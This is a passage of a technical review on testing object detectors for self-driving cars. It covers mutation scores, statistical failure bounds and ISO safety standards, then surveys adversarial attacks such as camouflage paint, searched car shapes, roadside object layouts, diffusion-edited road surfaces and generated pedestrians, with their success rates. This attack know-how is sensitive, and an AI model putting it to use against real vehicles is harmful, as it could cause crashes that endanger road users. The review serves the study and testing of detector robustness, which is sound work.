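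UAMTERS makes its altered copies with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network while it runs. One version switches off single neurons, with a probability between 10% and 50%, and the other switches off blocks of neighbouring neurons. The tester first discards images on which the original detector fails, then runs the original and the copies several times on the rest.

A detection by the original matches one by the copy if the two have the same label and an IoU above 0.5. Here a miss is an object that the original detects and the copy doesn't, and a ghost is one that only the copy reports. The miss score is

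miss score = misses ÷ (misses + matches)

If the copies miss 12 objects and match 48, the score is 12/(12 + 48) = 0.20. A second score also counts ghosts. If the copies report 5 of them, it is (12 + 5)/(12 + 48 + 5), or about 0.26. A higher score means the tests respond more strongly to damage in the detector.

Lu and colleagues tried this on detectors from three robots, none of them a car. One robot removes stickers from laptops, one dismantles laptops and one detects human faces. For the face detector, they compared three sets of photographs:

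| Faces in each photograph | Photographs | Share of copies killed | Miss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1,416 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4 to 9 | 309 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 10 or more | 88 | 100% | 0.19 |

The miss score can separate the three sets, but the usual measure, the share of copies killed, can't, because one photograph with a significantly different result is enough to kill a copy. On the sticker robot, the miss score also separated photographs of real laptops from generated ones, but which kind scored higher depended on the detector. With one detector, the real photographs scored 0.000 and the two generated sets scored 0.015 and 0.025. With another, the real photographs scored 0.274 and both generated sets scored 0.049. A tester therefore has to recalculate the score for each detector.

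A higher miss score does not always mean a more useful test, because the score measures the share of faces missed rather than the number. A photograph with three faces and a score of 0.50 yields about 1.5 misses, while one with ten faces and a score of 0.19 yields about 1.9. For a driving test, the tester would have to decide whether the share of missed objects or their number matters more.

The scores also rise with the amount of dropout, so two sets of tests are comparable only if the tester uses the same copies for both. Random damage is only one way for a detector to get worse. A detector trained on too few wheelchair users would miss them consistently, and tests can score highly against dropout without including any wheelchair users. It would be sensible to also keep older versions of the detector with known weaknesses and check that the tests expose them.

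### What failure rate the tests rule out

Suppose the detector passes every test. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the true rate is p and the n tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a perception module has no failures in n independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. A single real failure raises it to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

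Mutants of the same seed are not independent. They share a street, a camera and the same light, so if the detector copes with one of them, it is more likely to cope with the rest. Suppose the tester makes 30 mutants from each of 100 seeds. If ρ measures how similar the results within a seed are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same), the 3,000 mutants are worth about

3,000 ÷ (1 + 29ρ)

independent tests.

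| Similarity within a seed (ρ) | Equivalent independent tests | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, so the safe choice is to count seeds rather than mutants. If 100 independently chosen seeds with 30 mutants each produce no failures, then probably fewer than 3% of such seeds have any failing mutant, and the failure rate per mutant can't be higher than the share of seeds that do. Lowering this bound to 0.1% without assumptions about ρ takes 3,000 seeds, which aren't independent if they come from the same few drives.

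The bound applies only to scenes chosen in the same way. It does not hold for a guided search, which picks tests for their difficulty, and it does not estimate the error rate on the road, where cars don't appear at random. A camera that records ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so even an error rate of 0.1% would mean errors on 36 images an hour.

### How large a change the detector must withstand

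None of these four answers determines how difficult the tests should be. Almost any detector will fail if enough of a pedestrian is hidden, and at some point people fail too. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed in 2020 that a perception network should withstand every change that people can handle. Their requirements have three parts:

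- a precisely defined change, such as adding noise or moving an object
- the range over which people still perceive the scene correctly
- for each output, whether it should stay the same or change with the image

If an object moves, for example, its box should move with it but keep its size and label.

To find the range, a program increases the change step by step until people could no longer cope with it. The researchers used a formula based on studies of human vision to estimate whether a person would see the difference, rather than asking people each time. For one street photograph, the formula put the limit for invisible noise at a variance of 0.067, but the object detector YOLOv4 failed at 0.001, where it labelled a sign as a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed before, which breaks the requirement even though the new answer is better.

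The upper limit is doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such formulas, a variance of 0.067 changes a typical pixel by about 66 of the 255 brightness levels, which most people would see. The failure at 0.001 still counts, because that variance corresponds to about 8 levels. A person might just notice the noise but would still easily recognise the sign.

Hu and colleagues left changes such as different clothes on a pedestrian to future work, because no simple formula describes them. Most semantic mutations are of this type. A tester can still apply the idea by showing the mutants to people. If nearly everyone finds a pedestrian who is 60% hidden but few find one who is 90% hidden, the detector should be required to find the first but not the second. Passing such tests does not prove that the detector meets the requirement, because the tests sample only some of the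 possible changes. Hu and colleagues point out that a proof would need formal verification.

### What the safety standards ask for

Two international documents cover this kind of testing for road vehicles. The first is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. The causes ISO lists include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to changes in sensor input. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system brakes because it has mistaken a road sign for a vehicle, a detector error known as a ghost.

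ISO calls the circumstances that set off such an error a triggering condition. Its examples of suitable tests include adding possible triggering conditions and using test cases that cover many of the relevant scenarios, and semantic mutation can supply both. The standard has separate clauses for known scenarios, including one on verifying the sensing, and for the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. Mutation testing fits known scenarios more easily, because someone has to think of a mutation operator before a tool can apply it.

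The standard also separates the level of risk a manufacturer will accept from the evidence that the car meets it. ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is one accident per "X km", and its example of a validation target is an endurance run of "Y" hours without dangerous behaviour. The rule of three can connect the two. If the criterion were one accident per million kilometres, three million kilometres of representative driving without an accident would support it with 95% confidence. Mutated images can't replace those kilometres, because a failure rate per image does not convert into accidents per kilometre.

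The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the first to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It has sections on defining the range of inputs, choosing metrics and thresholds, testing AI components, and virtual versus physical testing. But ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Developers therefore have to build an argument for their own system and support it with evidence. That evidence could include scene coverage, mutation scores and failure bounds, but developers have to justify the values they choose.

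ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and by July ISO had a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448. The current edition of ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers developers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses.

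## How adversarial attacks differ from mutations, and attacks built from realistic scene changes

Testers and attackers can use the same scene changes, but they differ in how they choose the change and in what their results show. A tester might repaint a car in 500 random colours to measure how often a detector misses it, while an attacker might search for a colour that makes the detector miss it. Both need to know what the detector should report.

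### Mutations and attacks in one notation

As before, f changes the sensor reading x and g its correct interpretation y. Let θ stand for the settings of the change, such as the position, heading and colour of an added truck. The mutated test case is then (f_θ(x), g_θ(y)), and the error of the perception system P is

E(θ) = distance between P(f_θ(x)) and g_θ(y)

The system fails if E(θ) reaches the tolerance ε. Let Θ be the set of allowed settings, such as every position in the lane ahead combined with every colour truck makers sell.

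A mutation test draws settings at random from a chosen distribution over Θ and estimates the failure rate:

p = probability that E(θ) ≥ ε

An attack looks for the settings with the largest error:

worst case = maximum of E(θ) over all θ in Θ

The system is robust over Θ if even the worst case stays below ε.

Suppose a truck can be any of 1,000 equally likely colours. One detector misses it in a single shade of grey, and another misses it in 500 colours. Their failure rates are 0.1% and 50%, but neither is robust because each misses the truck in at least one colour. The failure rate also depends on how often each colour occurs. If a tenth of real trucks are that shade of grey, a tester who draws colours from real traffic will measure a failure rate of 10% for the first detector instead of 0.1%, although its worst case is still a missed truck.

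### What a failure or a pass proves

A single valid failure proves that the system is not robust over Θ, whether the tester found it by chance or by searching. For a failure to be valid, its settings must belong to Θ and the expected answer must be right.

Tests that pass can't prove robustness unless they cover every allowed combination of changes. Suppose an added van can have 1,000 positions, 36 headings and 100 colours, which makes 3.6 million combinations. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent passes suggest a failure rate below 0.1%. Up to 3,600 combinations could still fail, and an attacker needs only one. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove robustness either, because a better search might find a failure.

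Allowing an attacker a larger set of changes can only increase the worst-case error or leave it the same. A module that is robust to a large set of changes is therefore robust to any smaller set within it, but it may still fail on changes outside that set. A typical pixel attack may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Adding a white truck to dark asphalt can change pixels by 150 levels, so resistance to the pixel attack does not by itself show that the module can handle the truck.

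Adversarial attacks and mutations also differ in their expected answers. Suppose a detector always outputs the same boxes for a street, and those boxes are correct for the seed image. The detector is perfectly robust to small pixel changes to that image, but it misses every truck that a tester adds. Experiments are needed to determine whether real detectors that resist one kind of change also tend to resist the other.

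Searching also makes false alarms more likely. An attack searches for inputs where the system's output disagrees with the expected answer, and they can disagree because the expected answer is wrong. If a search can change a cow's appearance freely, it may produce an animal that people would call a horse, even though the expected answer is still "cow". Failures found by search therefore need at least as much checking as failures found by random mutation.

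### How many random tries a failure takes

In the semImFuzz camera test, about 0.6% of random mutants exposed an inconsistency in at least one of five networks. If every try has a 0.6% chance of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 500 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

For EfficientPS alone, the rate was 477 in 150,000, or 0.32%, so reaching the same probability would take about 940 tries. Adding an object takes 0.6 seconds and running the network takes 0.8 seconds, so those tries would take about 22 minutes. Counting only the estimated 225 to 270 real failures roughly doubles the number of tries. Even so, an attacker who can run the network on edited pictures may not need a clever search.

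However, mutants of the same scene probably don't fail independently. Suppose 6% of scenes are difficult and 10% of the mutants fail there, while none fail elsewhere. The overall rate is still 0.6%. A tester who makes one mutant from each of 500 random scenes has a 95% chance of finding a failure. A tester who makes all 500 from one random scene has a 6% chance, because they will almost certainly find a failure if the scene is difficult and never otherwise. This difference matters to an attacker who wants a car to fail at one particular junction.

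Dependence between mutants' results can also help an attacker. Guided searches rely on similar mutants tending to fail together, and use drops in the detector's confidence to choose which mutants to try next.

### Attack families and what each assumes

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each setting would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs and has to find what works by trial and error.

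| Family | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Many pixels, each by a small amount | Access to the digital image before the network receives it |
| Patches | A pattern on a billboard, a road or a vehicle | Access to the surface |
| Whole-surface changes | The paint or texture of an entire object | Control of the object |
| Shaped objects | The form of an object, such as a traffic cone | A way to make the object and put it near the road |
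| Placed objects | The positions of ordinary objects | A way to move them |
| Sensor interference | The light that reaches a camera or lidar | Special equipment near the car |

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that object detectors generally resist tiny pixel changes better than image classifiers do. Patches have stronger effects, but people tend to notice them. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the requirements of eight physical attacks, including its own. All eight depend on where the attacker places something, four need a patch, and five need white-box access.

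Outsiders seldom have white-box access to a company's detector, though Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* that many commercial systems build on published networks. The company's own developers always have this access, so they can run white-box searches as tests even if no outsider could.

Of these families, the attacks that repaint, reshape or move an object are semantic mutations with settings chosen by search.

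### Searching for an object's worst appearance

In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020), Shetty, Fritz and Schiele searched for object appearances that made the object detector YOLOv3 fail on everyday photographs from COCO. Their program removes an object such as a dog, fills the gap with background, and redraws the dog in the same pose with a different appearance.

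To keep the object a dog, the program blends the appearances of n real dogs. If V_jk is the numerical code for part k of dog j, the new code for that part is

α_1k V_1k + α_2k V_2k + ... + α_nk V_nk

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1. Each part has its own weights, so the program can combine the head of one dog with the legs of another, but it can't move far from the real examples. It uses the detector's gradient to adjust the weights in ten steps.

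| Photographs | mAP |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 |
| One object with a new appearance | 62.4 |
| One object with a new appearance and position | 59.5 |
| Two objects with new appearances and positions | 46.5 |

The paper's abstract attributes a drop of more than 20 points to changing one object's appearance, but the results show a drop of 18.8 points from changing appearance alone and 21.7 points from changing both appearance and position.

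The search may not account for the whole drop. The photographs came from the detector's training data, which helps explain why the detector scored 81.2 on them before any changes, but only 46.1 on COCO's test images. Redrawing an object removes some of that advantage. Redrawing can also leave flaws, because the program draws each object at only 128 × 128 pixels. Redrawing the objects with their original appearance would be a suitable control.

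The detector's confidence also fell for 59% to 62% of the objects that the program had not edited. This is weaker evidence of interference than it seems, because random variation would lower confidence about half the time.

Shetty and colleagues showed each of 250 edited objects to three people. A majority accepted the original label for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of real objects. The raters mostly scored the edited objects between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how typical they looked, while most real objects scored 4 or 5. The detector was also worse at recognising unusual real objects. As with other edited images, the share of wrong labels may be higher among the detector's failures than among all the edits.

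The failures had four main causes:

- The object blended into the background.
- The object moved and partly covered another one.
- A small change in colour or texture made the object resemble another class to the detector.
- The surroundings outweighed the object's own features, as when the detector labelled a white dog near some sheep as a sheep.

For comparison, the researchers ran a pixel attack that could change each pixel inside one object's box by up to 8 of 255 levels. It lowered the mAP on these photographs to 58.7, almost the same result as changing one object's appearance and position. The two attacks may still exploit different weaknesses.

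The method worked less well on BDD100K, a driving dataset. BDD100K has only ten well-separated classes, so making the detector confuse one class with another took large, unrealistic changes. The edits looked more realistic when the goal was only to make the detector miss the object. Testers looking for wrong labels in street scenes are therefore likely to get more false alarms than those looking for missed objects.

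### Searching for a car's worst shape or position

*SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar search to lidar. The researchers, who worked at the self-driving car company Cruise, inserted five types of car into 500 scans from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested PointPillars, a detector that uses laser points to predict boxes around objects.

A neural network represents each car's shape as 256 numbers. The tool places the car in the scan, moves the laser points that would hit it onto its surface and uses the detector's gradient to adjust the shape. If z₀ is the code of the original car and z the code of the new one, the tool minimises

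detection score + λ × (distance between z and z₀)²

where a larger λ keeps the new shape closer to the original. The first term also gives more weight to boxes that overlap the inserted car well. The tool can change the car's position and heading instead of its shape. Either way, the car must touch the ground and must not overlap other objects.

Chen and colleagues plotted the share of inserted cars the detector found at each confidence threshold from 0 to 1. The area under this curve equals the average confidence of the best box near each car. For example, if the detector gives one car 0.9 and another 0.1, the area is 0.5.

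| Car | Original | Random shape | Searched shape | Random position | Searched position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.683 | 0.580 |
| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 | 0.705 | 0.574 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.571 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 | 0.611 | 0.489 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.648 |

The random shape changes were as large as the searched ones, measured by the distance between codes, but they lowered the confidence by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.29 for the search. The direction of the change therefore mattered much more than its size. For position, random changes lowered the confidence by 0.06 on average and the search lowered it by 0.17. This gap is smaller, possibly because a position has only six numbers to vary, while a shape has 256.

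The comparison favours the search because it compares the best of 40 search steps with a single random shape. Using the best of 40 random shapes would have been a fairer test of random mutation.

The shapes found by the search still lowered the detector's confidence after small random changes. Adding noise raised the coupe's score only from 0.466 to 0.469, so shapes similar to a failing one also fail. The shapes also lowered the detector's confidence when the researchers moved the cars to other scenes and turned them in other directions.

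Recurring features among these cars included a low chassis and a small windscreen. Developers can search their recordings for real cars with similar shapes. A real car that the detector also misses would be better evidence than a generated one, because the tool assumes that every laser beam that hits the car returns a point, which isn't true of real lidars.

### Placing ordinary objects by the roadside

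TrashFuzz, a tool by Sun and colleagues, moves and swaps bins, benches, trees and other ordinary roadside objects without changing the appearance or shape of anything. It tests the complete Apollo 7.0 driving system in a simulator and needs only black-box access.

TrashFuzz defines the allowed set, Θ, with 12 formulas translated from the written guidelines of two Singapore government agencies and three waste companies. For example, trees must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and bins must not block a road or footpath. Among random layouts, 56% of those with one object obeyed all the rules, but only 1.6% of those with seven did. The second figure is close to the 1.7% (0.56⁷) expected if each object independently had a 56% chance of being legal. A tester who places seven objects at random would therefore need about 60 layouts to get one that obeys the rules. TrashFuzz discards illegal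 changes as it goes.

In TrashFuzz, the expected answer is a stated requirement that the car obey Chinese traffic law. For each law, the tool calculates how close the car came to breaking it. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reaches 90, the margin is 10 km/h. TrashFuzz changes the objects one at a time and uses the change that affected the margin most to build the next layout.

Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws tested. In most cases it hesitated or failed to continue, for example because it mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. One layout led it to treat a red light as green. Sun and colleagues attribute this to an overloaded traffic-light module, a fault that tests on single images would probably miss.

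To measure how well the search works, the team split the laws into 82 ways of breaking them. With no added objects, Apollo broke the laws in an average of 7 ways. With seven objects and 620 simulated drives, TrashFuzz found an average of 19.75 ways, while a genetic algorithm found 18.25. Each average comes from only four repetitions, with results between 15 and 23, so this is weak evidence that TrashFuzz searches better. The comparison also leaves out random legal layouts, so it doesn't measure how much either search improves on random mutation.

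### Steering mutations by what the network attends to

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compares steered and random mutation. The tool uses heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In the driving experiment, it changes the shape of a simulated road and again tests the steering network DAVE-2, not an object detector.

Twelve points define each road. The tool records heatmaps while the car drives and looks for sections where the heatmaps change most between frames, since earlier work links such changes to poor driving. It then moves one point sideways, and is more likely to choose a point in those sections. DeepJanus, the random method, chooses among all points with equal probability. A road counts as a failure if the car leaves it.

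| Rounds of mutation | Roads failed, random | Roads failed, XMutant (best version at 15 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 36% |
| 15 | 65% | 95% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% |

The experiment used 55 roads, so 95% means 52 roads and 65% means 36. After 15 rounds, the nine versions of XMutant had exposed failures on 75% to 95% of the roads. The 95% figure is partly a result of picking the best version afterwards, but all nine beat random mutation at that point. By 30 rounds, random mutation had closed much of the gap, so guiding the mutations saved simulated drives but exposed few additional failing roads. Using the heatmaps to decide whether to move a point left or right didn't clearly help.

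Steering made a larger difference for handwritten digits. After 100 rounds, the best version had found failures for 44% of the digits, compared with 6% for random mutation. But people read only about 70% of the failing digits it produced as the original number, so about 30% of these failures could be false alarms. Random mutation preserved the label even less often. Steering can therefore reduce false alarms if it reaches a failure with smaller changes, even though searching for failures generally makes wrong labels more likely.

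### Attacks with image generators

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which can change a scene more freely than a tool that blends or moves existing objects. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes keeping a car in an image and generating new surroundings, guided by the detector's error. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm that chooses words for an image generator's prompt to produce hazardous scenes.

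Fang and colleagues edit a vehicle's surface so that it resembles its surroundings or something common in the scene. They train the editor against a known detector, and it can then edit new images without a separate search for each one. The edits lowered average precision at an IoU of 0.5 by more than 38%, though the test images were everyday and aerial photographs, not recordings from cars. In the semImFuzz test, random repainting rarely caused failures. The two studies' measures and systems differ too much to calculate the effect of the search, but a detector that rarely fails on random colours may still fail on other surfaces.

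Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model to look for realistic changes to the road surface, such as shadows and wet patches. They attacked MapTR, which maps lane dividers and road edges from six cameras and is not an object detector. The white-box attack, MIRAGE, reduced the number of road boundaries that MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. The team then checked how many of the lost detections were restored by three defences: JPEG compression and median filtering, which smooth out fine detail, and diffusion purification, which adds noise to the image and removes it again.

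| Attack | Detections lost | Restored by JPEG compression | Restored by median filtering | Restored by diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 72% | 54% | 81% | 80% |
| Roadside patches | 19% | 66% | 87% | 84% |
| MIRAGE | 58% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

The pixel attack did more damage, but the defences undid most of it. These defences are designed to remove fine noise, so they can't be expected to remove a shadow. Adding such a filter may therefore protect against pixel attacks but do very little against changes to the scene.

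Some of MIRAGE's effect may come from something other than shadows or wet roads. The search removed the same share of detections, 58%, without any instruction to produce shadows, so it may have found other patterns. In a trial with three scenes, the smallest search range already removed 45.5% of detections, and a range about six times as large removed 54.5%. Rebuilding the images with the diffusion model may have caused part of the loss, which a control edit could measure. Two vision-language models, rather than people, judged the realism of the images. They accepted 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images, compared with 97% and 99% of the originals.

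Such failures are common even without an attack. MapTR missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unedited samples, although most of these errors were minor. The team also copied the patterns roughly in chalk on a closed private road, and MapTR's output changed in the intended direction, but this single small demonstration gives no success rate.

### Random and guided search with the same budget

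*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares random and guided search more fairly, because both could query the detectors equally often. The researchers generated three-dimensional pedestrians and inserted them into nuScenes recordings, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car. Two object detectors had to find each pedestrian: YOLOv10x, which uses a camera, and MambaFusion, which combines camera and lidar data.

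A language model edits a short description of the pedestrian's shape and appearance, and an image generator turns the edited description into an object. The attack is black-box, but the attacker sees the detectors' boxes and confidence scores. Each round tests one pedestrian from four angles with both detectors, which takes eight queries. A budget of 800 queries therefore allows 100 rounds. The table shows how often both detectors missed the pedestrian.

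| Method | 200 queries | 400 queries | 800 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 2.8% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| Greedy search, which picks the edit that helps most at each step | 31.5% | 37.0% | 61.2% |
| Language model that uses the scores | 37.0% | 45.9% | 64.0% |

Without any search, both detectors missed 1% of the generated pedestrians. Most of the improvement came from using the confidence scores at all, since the language model beat the simple greedy search by only 2.8 points at the full budget. A tester with limited queries can therefore gain a lot from a simple guided search.

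An outsider might not be able to query a car's detectors 800 times, but detectors that the search had not used often missed the pedestrians too. When Li and colleagues replaced YOLOv10x with another camera detector, both detectors in the new pair missed the pedestrian in 53.7% of cases. When they replaced MambaFusion instead, both missed it in 66.2%. Keeping a network's internals secret therefore gives limited protection against this kind of attack.

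The search also had to keep each pedestrian similar to real ones. Without that restriction, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 80.4%, but the shapes became much less natural. Li and colleagues measured naturalness by body size and with a network that compared each shape with laser scans of 71,073 real pedestrians. These measures don't show how many of the successful shapes people would recognise as pedestrians, so the share of false alarms among the 64% is unknown.

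## Whether mutation results predict resistance to attack

If ranking object detectors by their failure rate on the same mutated street scenes also showed which ones best resist attacks, testers could skip much of the work of attacking each detector. No published study appears to have checked this by measuring both on the same group of detectors. Shetty, Fritz and Schiele ran both a pixel attack and their search for an object's worst appearance, but only on YOLOv3, and testing one detector can't show whether the two kinds of resistance are correlated.

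The closest evidence comes from studies that compare attacks with corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad weather. This evidence is indirect because corruptions don't change what is in the scene. Many benchmarks don't make this comparison. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, covers corruptions but not attacks.

### Sixty-one detectors on everyday photographs

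The largest comparison is in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which tested 61 object detectors on COCO photographs under attacks and under 23 corruptions of medium severity. The attacks used the detector's gradient and could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The researchers gave each detector two scores: its lowest mAP under any attack and its lowest mAP under any corruption.

Detectors that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also did better on corrupted ones, but scores on corrupted photographs did not correlate with scores under attack. For example, the detector TOOD did fairly well on corrupted images, but under attack one version of it was among the better detectors and another was among the worst.

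This is weaker evidence against a link than the number of detectors suggests. Almost every detector failed on a few corruptions, such as simulated fog and motion blur, so their lowest scores were all very low and hardly differed. The researchers acknowledge that little can be concluded from such scores, although they report the same findings for average scores. They also used general-purpose attacks, which may miss weaknesses specific to detectors.

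The same project tested 76 segmentation networks. There the attack was too strong and reduced almost every network's score to nearly zero, so the networks again could not be compared. With an attack that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, networks that resisted corruptions better also tended to resist the attack better, but the correlation was not strong.

### Seven driving detectors

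*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2023) tested seven driving detectors on corruptions and attacks. Four convert the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above, before detecting objects. The table shows the five camera-only detectors and their average mAP over 12 corruptions.

| Detector | Bird's-eye view? | mAP, original images | mAP, corrupted images |
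|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 29.8 | 8.2 |
| BEVDet | Yes | 29.2 | 13.6 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 33.2 | 17.3 |
| DETR3D | No | 34.7 | 21.4 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 37.0 | 23.6 |

FCOS3D and BEVDet were about equally accurate on the original images, but BEVDet did much better on corrupted ones. Under pixel attacks, however, the bird's-eye-view detectors generally did worse than the others. BEVFormer had the best score on both original and corrupted images, but it fell to 6.3, one of the lowest scores, when an attack could change each pixel by at most 1 of 255 levels.

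This is the clearest evidence against a link, because the detectors are of similar size and all process street scenes. But it covers only five detectors, and the result may depend on the attacker's goal. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, 2023) found that bird's-eye-view detectors were more resistant to attacks meant to misplace bounding boxes.

The other two detectors use lidar as well as cameras, and neither corruptions nor attacks on the camera images affected them much. Including them in a correlation would make resistance to corruptions and resistance to attacks seem related, but only because neither test altered the lidar data. One of them, BEVFusion, was less robust when the researchers altered both the images and the lidar points. A fair comparison therefore needs detectors with the same sensors.

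### Where a link could come from

Mutation results may be linked to resistance to attack through a detector's reliance on context. If the detector recognises cars partly by the road around them, both a mutation and an attack could cause errors by changing the road. The link may also come from reliance on fragile features, such as fine texture, which many different changes can disrupt.

There is some evidence that detectors share such weaknesses. Li and colleagues generated pedestrians to fool two detectors on nuScenes recordings, and both detectors also missed these pedestrians in 58.9% of cases on KITTI, a dataset recorded with different sensors. This shows that one attack works in several settings, but a detector with this weakness could still do well on random mutations.

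Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*. They searched for the most damaging colour shift, motion blur, and scaling and shifting of the image for each of ten camera detectors. Ranking the detectors by their published mAP scores gives a correlation of 0.75 between the colour and scaling results.

Accuracy could explain this, since an accurate detector starts with a higher score in both tests. A partial correlation removes that effect. If A and B are the two test results and C is accuracy on the original images, it is

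(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

where r_AB is the rank correlation between A and B, and so on. Here r_AC is 0.76 and r_BC is 0.33, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.8. So accuracy doesn't explain why detectors that resist one of these searched changes also resist the other. However, the ten detectors come from only six design families, and both results are worst cases. They don't show that a failure rate on random changes predicts anything about attacks.

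*ARMOR* (2026) reports that resistance to weather correlates with resistance to patches in aerial-image detectors trained with random patches. But the training images also included weather corruptions, which may be why the detectors resisted weather.

### Average results and worst cases

The main argument against a link between mutation results and resistance to attack is that random mutations measure average performance, while an attacker looks for the worst case. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an ordinary car had an average detection score of 89.6 across noon, sunset, night, fog and rain. Paint designed to fool detectors lowered the average to 2.9, while an older camouflage lowered it only to 86.5. A tester who tried only the older camouflage would have concluded that the detector was secure.

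*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) includes a real-world test of six detectors in sunlight, shadow and dim light. The table shows average precision for a car with ordinary paint and one with FCA, an earlier adversarial camouflage.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Adversarial paint | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.3 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
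| YOLOX | 88.1 | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 95.0 | 81.2 | 13.8 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 94.0 | 65.4 | 28.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 94.8 | 77.2 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.9 | 74.5 | 21.4 |

The rank correlation between the detectors' scores with ordinary paint and with adversarial paint is only 0.26. The detector that scored best with ordinary paint lost 21 points with adversarial paint, while YOLOX went from second worst to best. However, six detectors are too few to rule out a stronger correlation, and testing ordinary paint in changing light is not mutation testing.

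Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between the average and worst case depends heavily on the number of attempts. In one experiment, they made five random attempts per frame and kept the most damaging, which lowered the mAP of a small version of BEVFormer from 0.132 to between 0.112 and 0.122. Settings found by search lowered it to 0.007 or less, even though the team searched on only 5% of the frames and reused the settings on the rest.

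In another experiment, random and guided search each had up to 2,000 tries. The table shows how many objects two versions of the detector PETR still found per frame. Without any change, the first version found 38.4 objects per frame and the second found 36.4.

| Change | First version, random | First version, guided | Second version, random | Second version, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 24.4 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
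| Scaling and shifting | 19.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Motion blur | 23.6 | 21.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Random search caused most of the damage that guided search did, and gave the same ranking of the two detectors for every change. These results come from only five frames, but they suggest an improvement to mutation testing that takes little extra work. A tester who makes many mutants of each seed can record the worst valid result for each seed as well as the overall failure rate. The worst results probably predict resistance to an attack that uses the same kind of change better than the overall failure rate does.

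Wang and colleagues present BEVDet as proof that random tests mislead, because it had coped well with corruptions in earlier work but scored zero in all three of their searches. The contrast may be smaller, because random tests had already shown some weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' test, BEVDet kept 46% of its mAP on corrupted images, compared with 64% for BEVFormer. The other nine detectors all kept part of their score in every search, so it is also worth checking whether a fault in the evaluation caused BEVDet's zeros.

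### Six lidar detectors on a graded scale

*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) presents a scale that runs from random changes to attacks and applies it to six lidar detectors on the KITTI dataset, changing 25% or 50% of the laser points on each detected object.

| Level | Change to the points on each object |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Random points move slightly in random directions |
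| 2 | Random points move towards the object's centre |
| 3 | Outer points move towards the centre |
| 4 | Points appear or disappear at random |
| 5 | Outer points appear or disappear |
| 6 | An attack exploits the particular detector's weaknesses |

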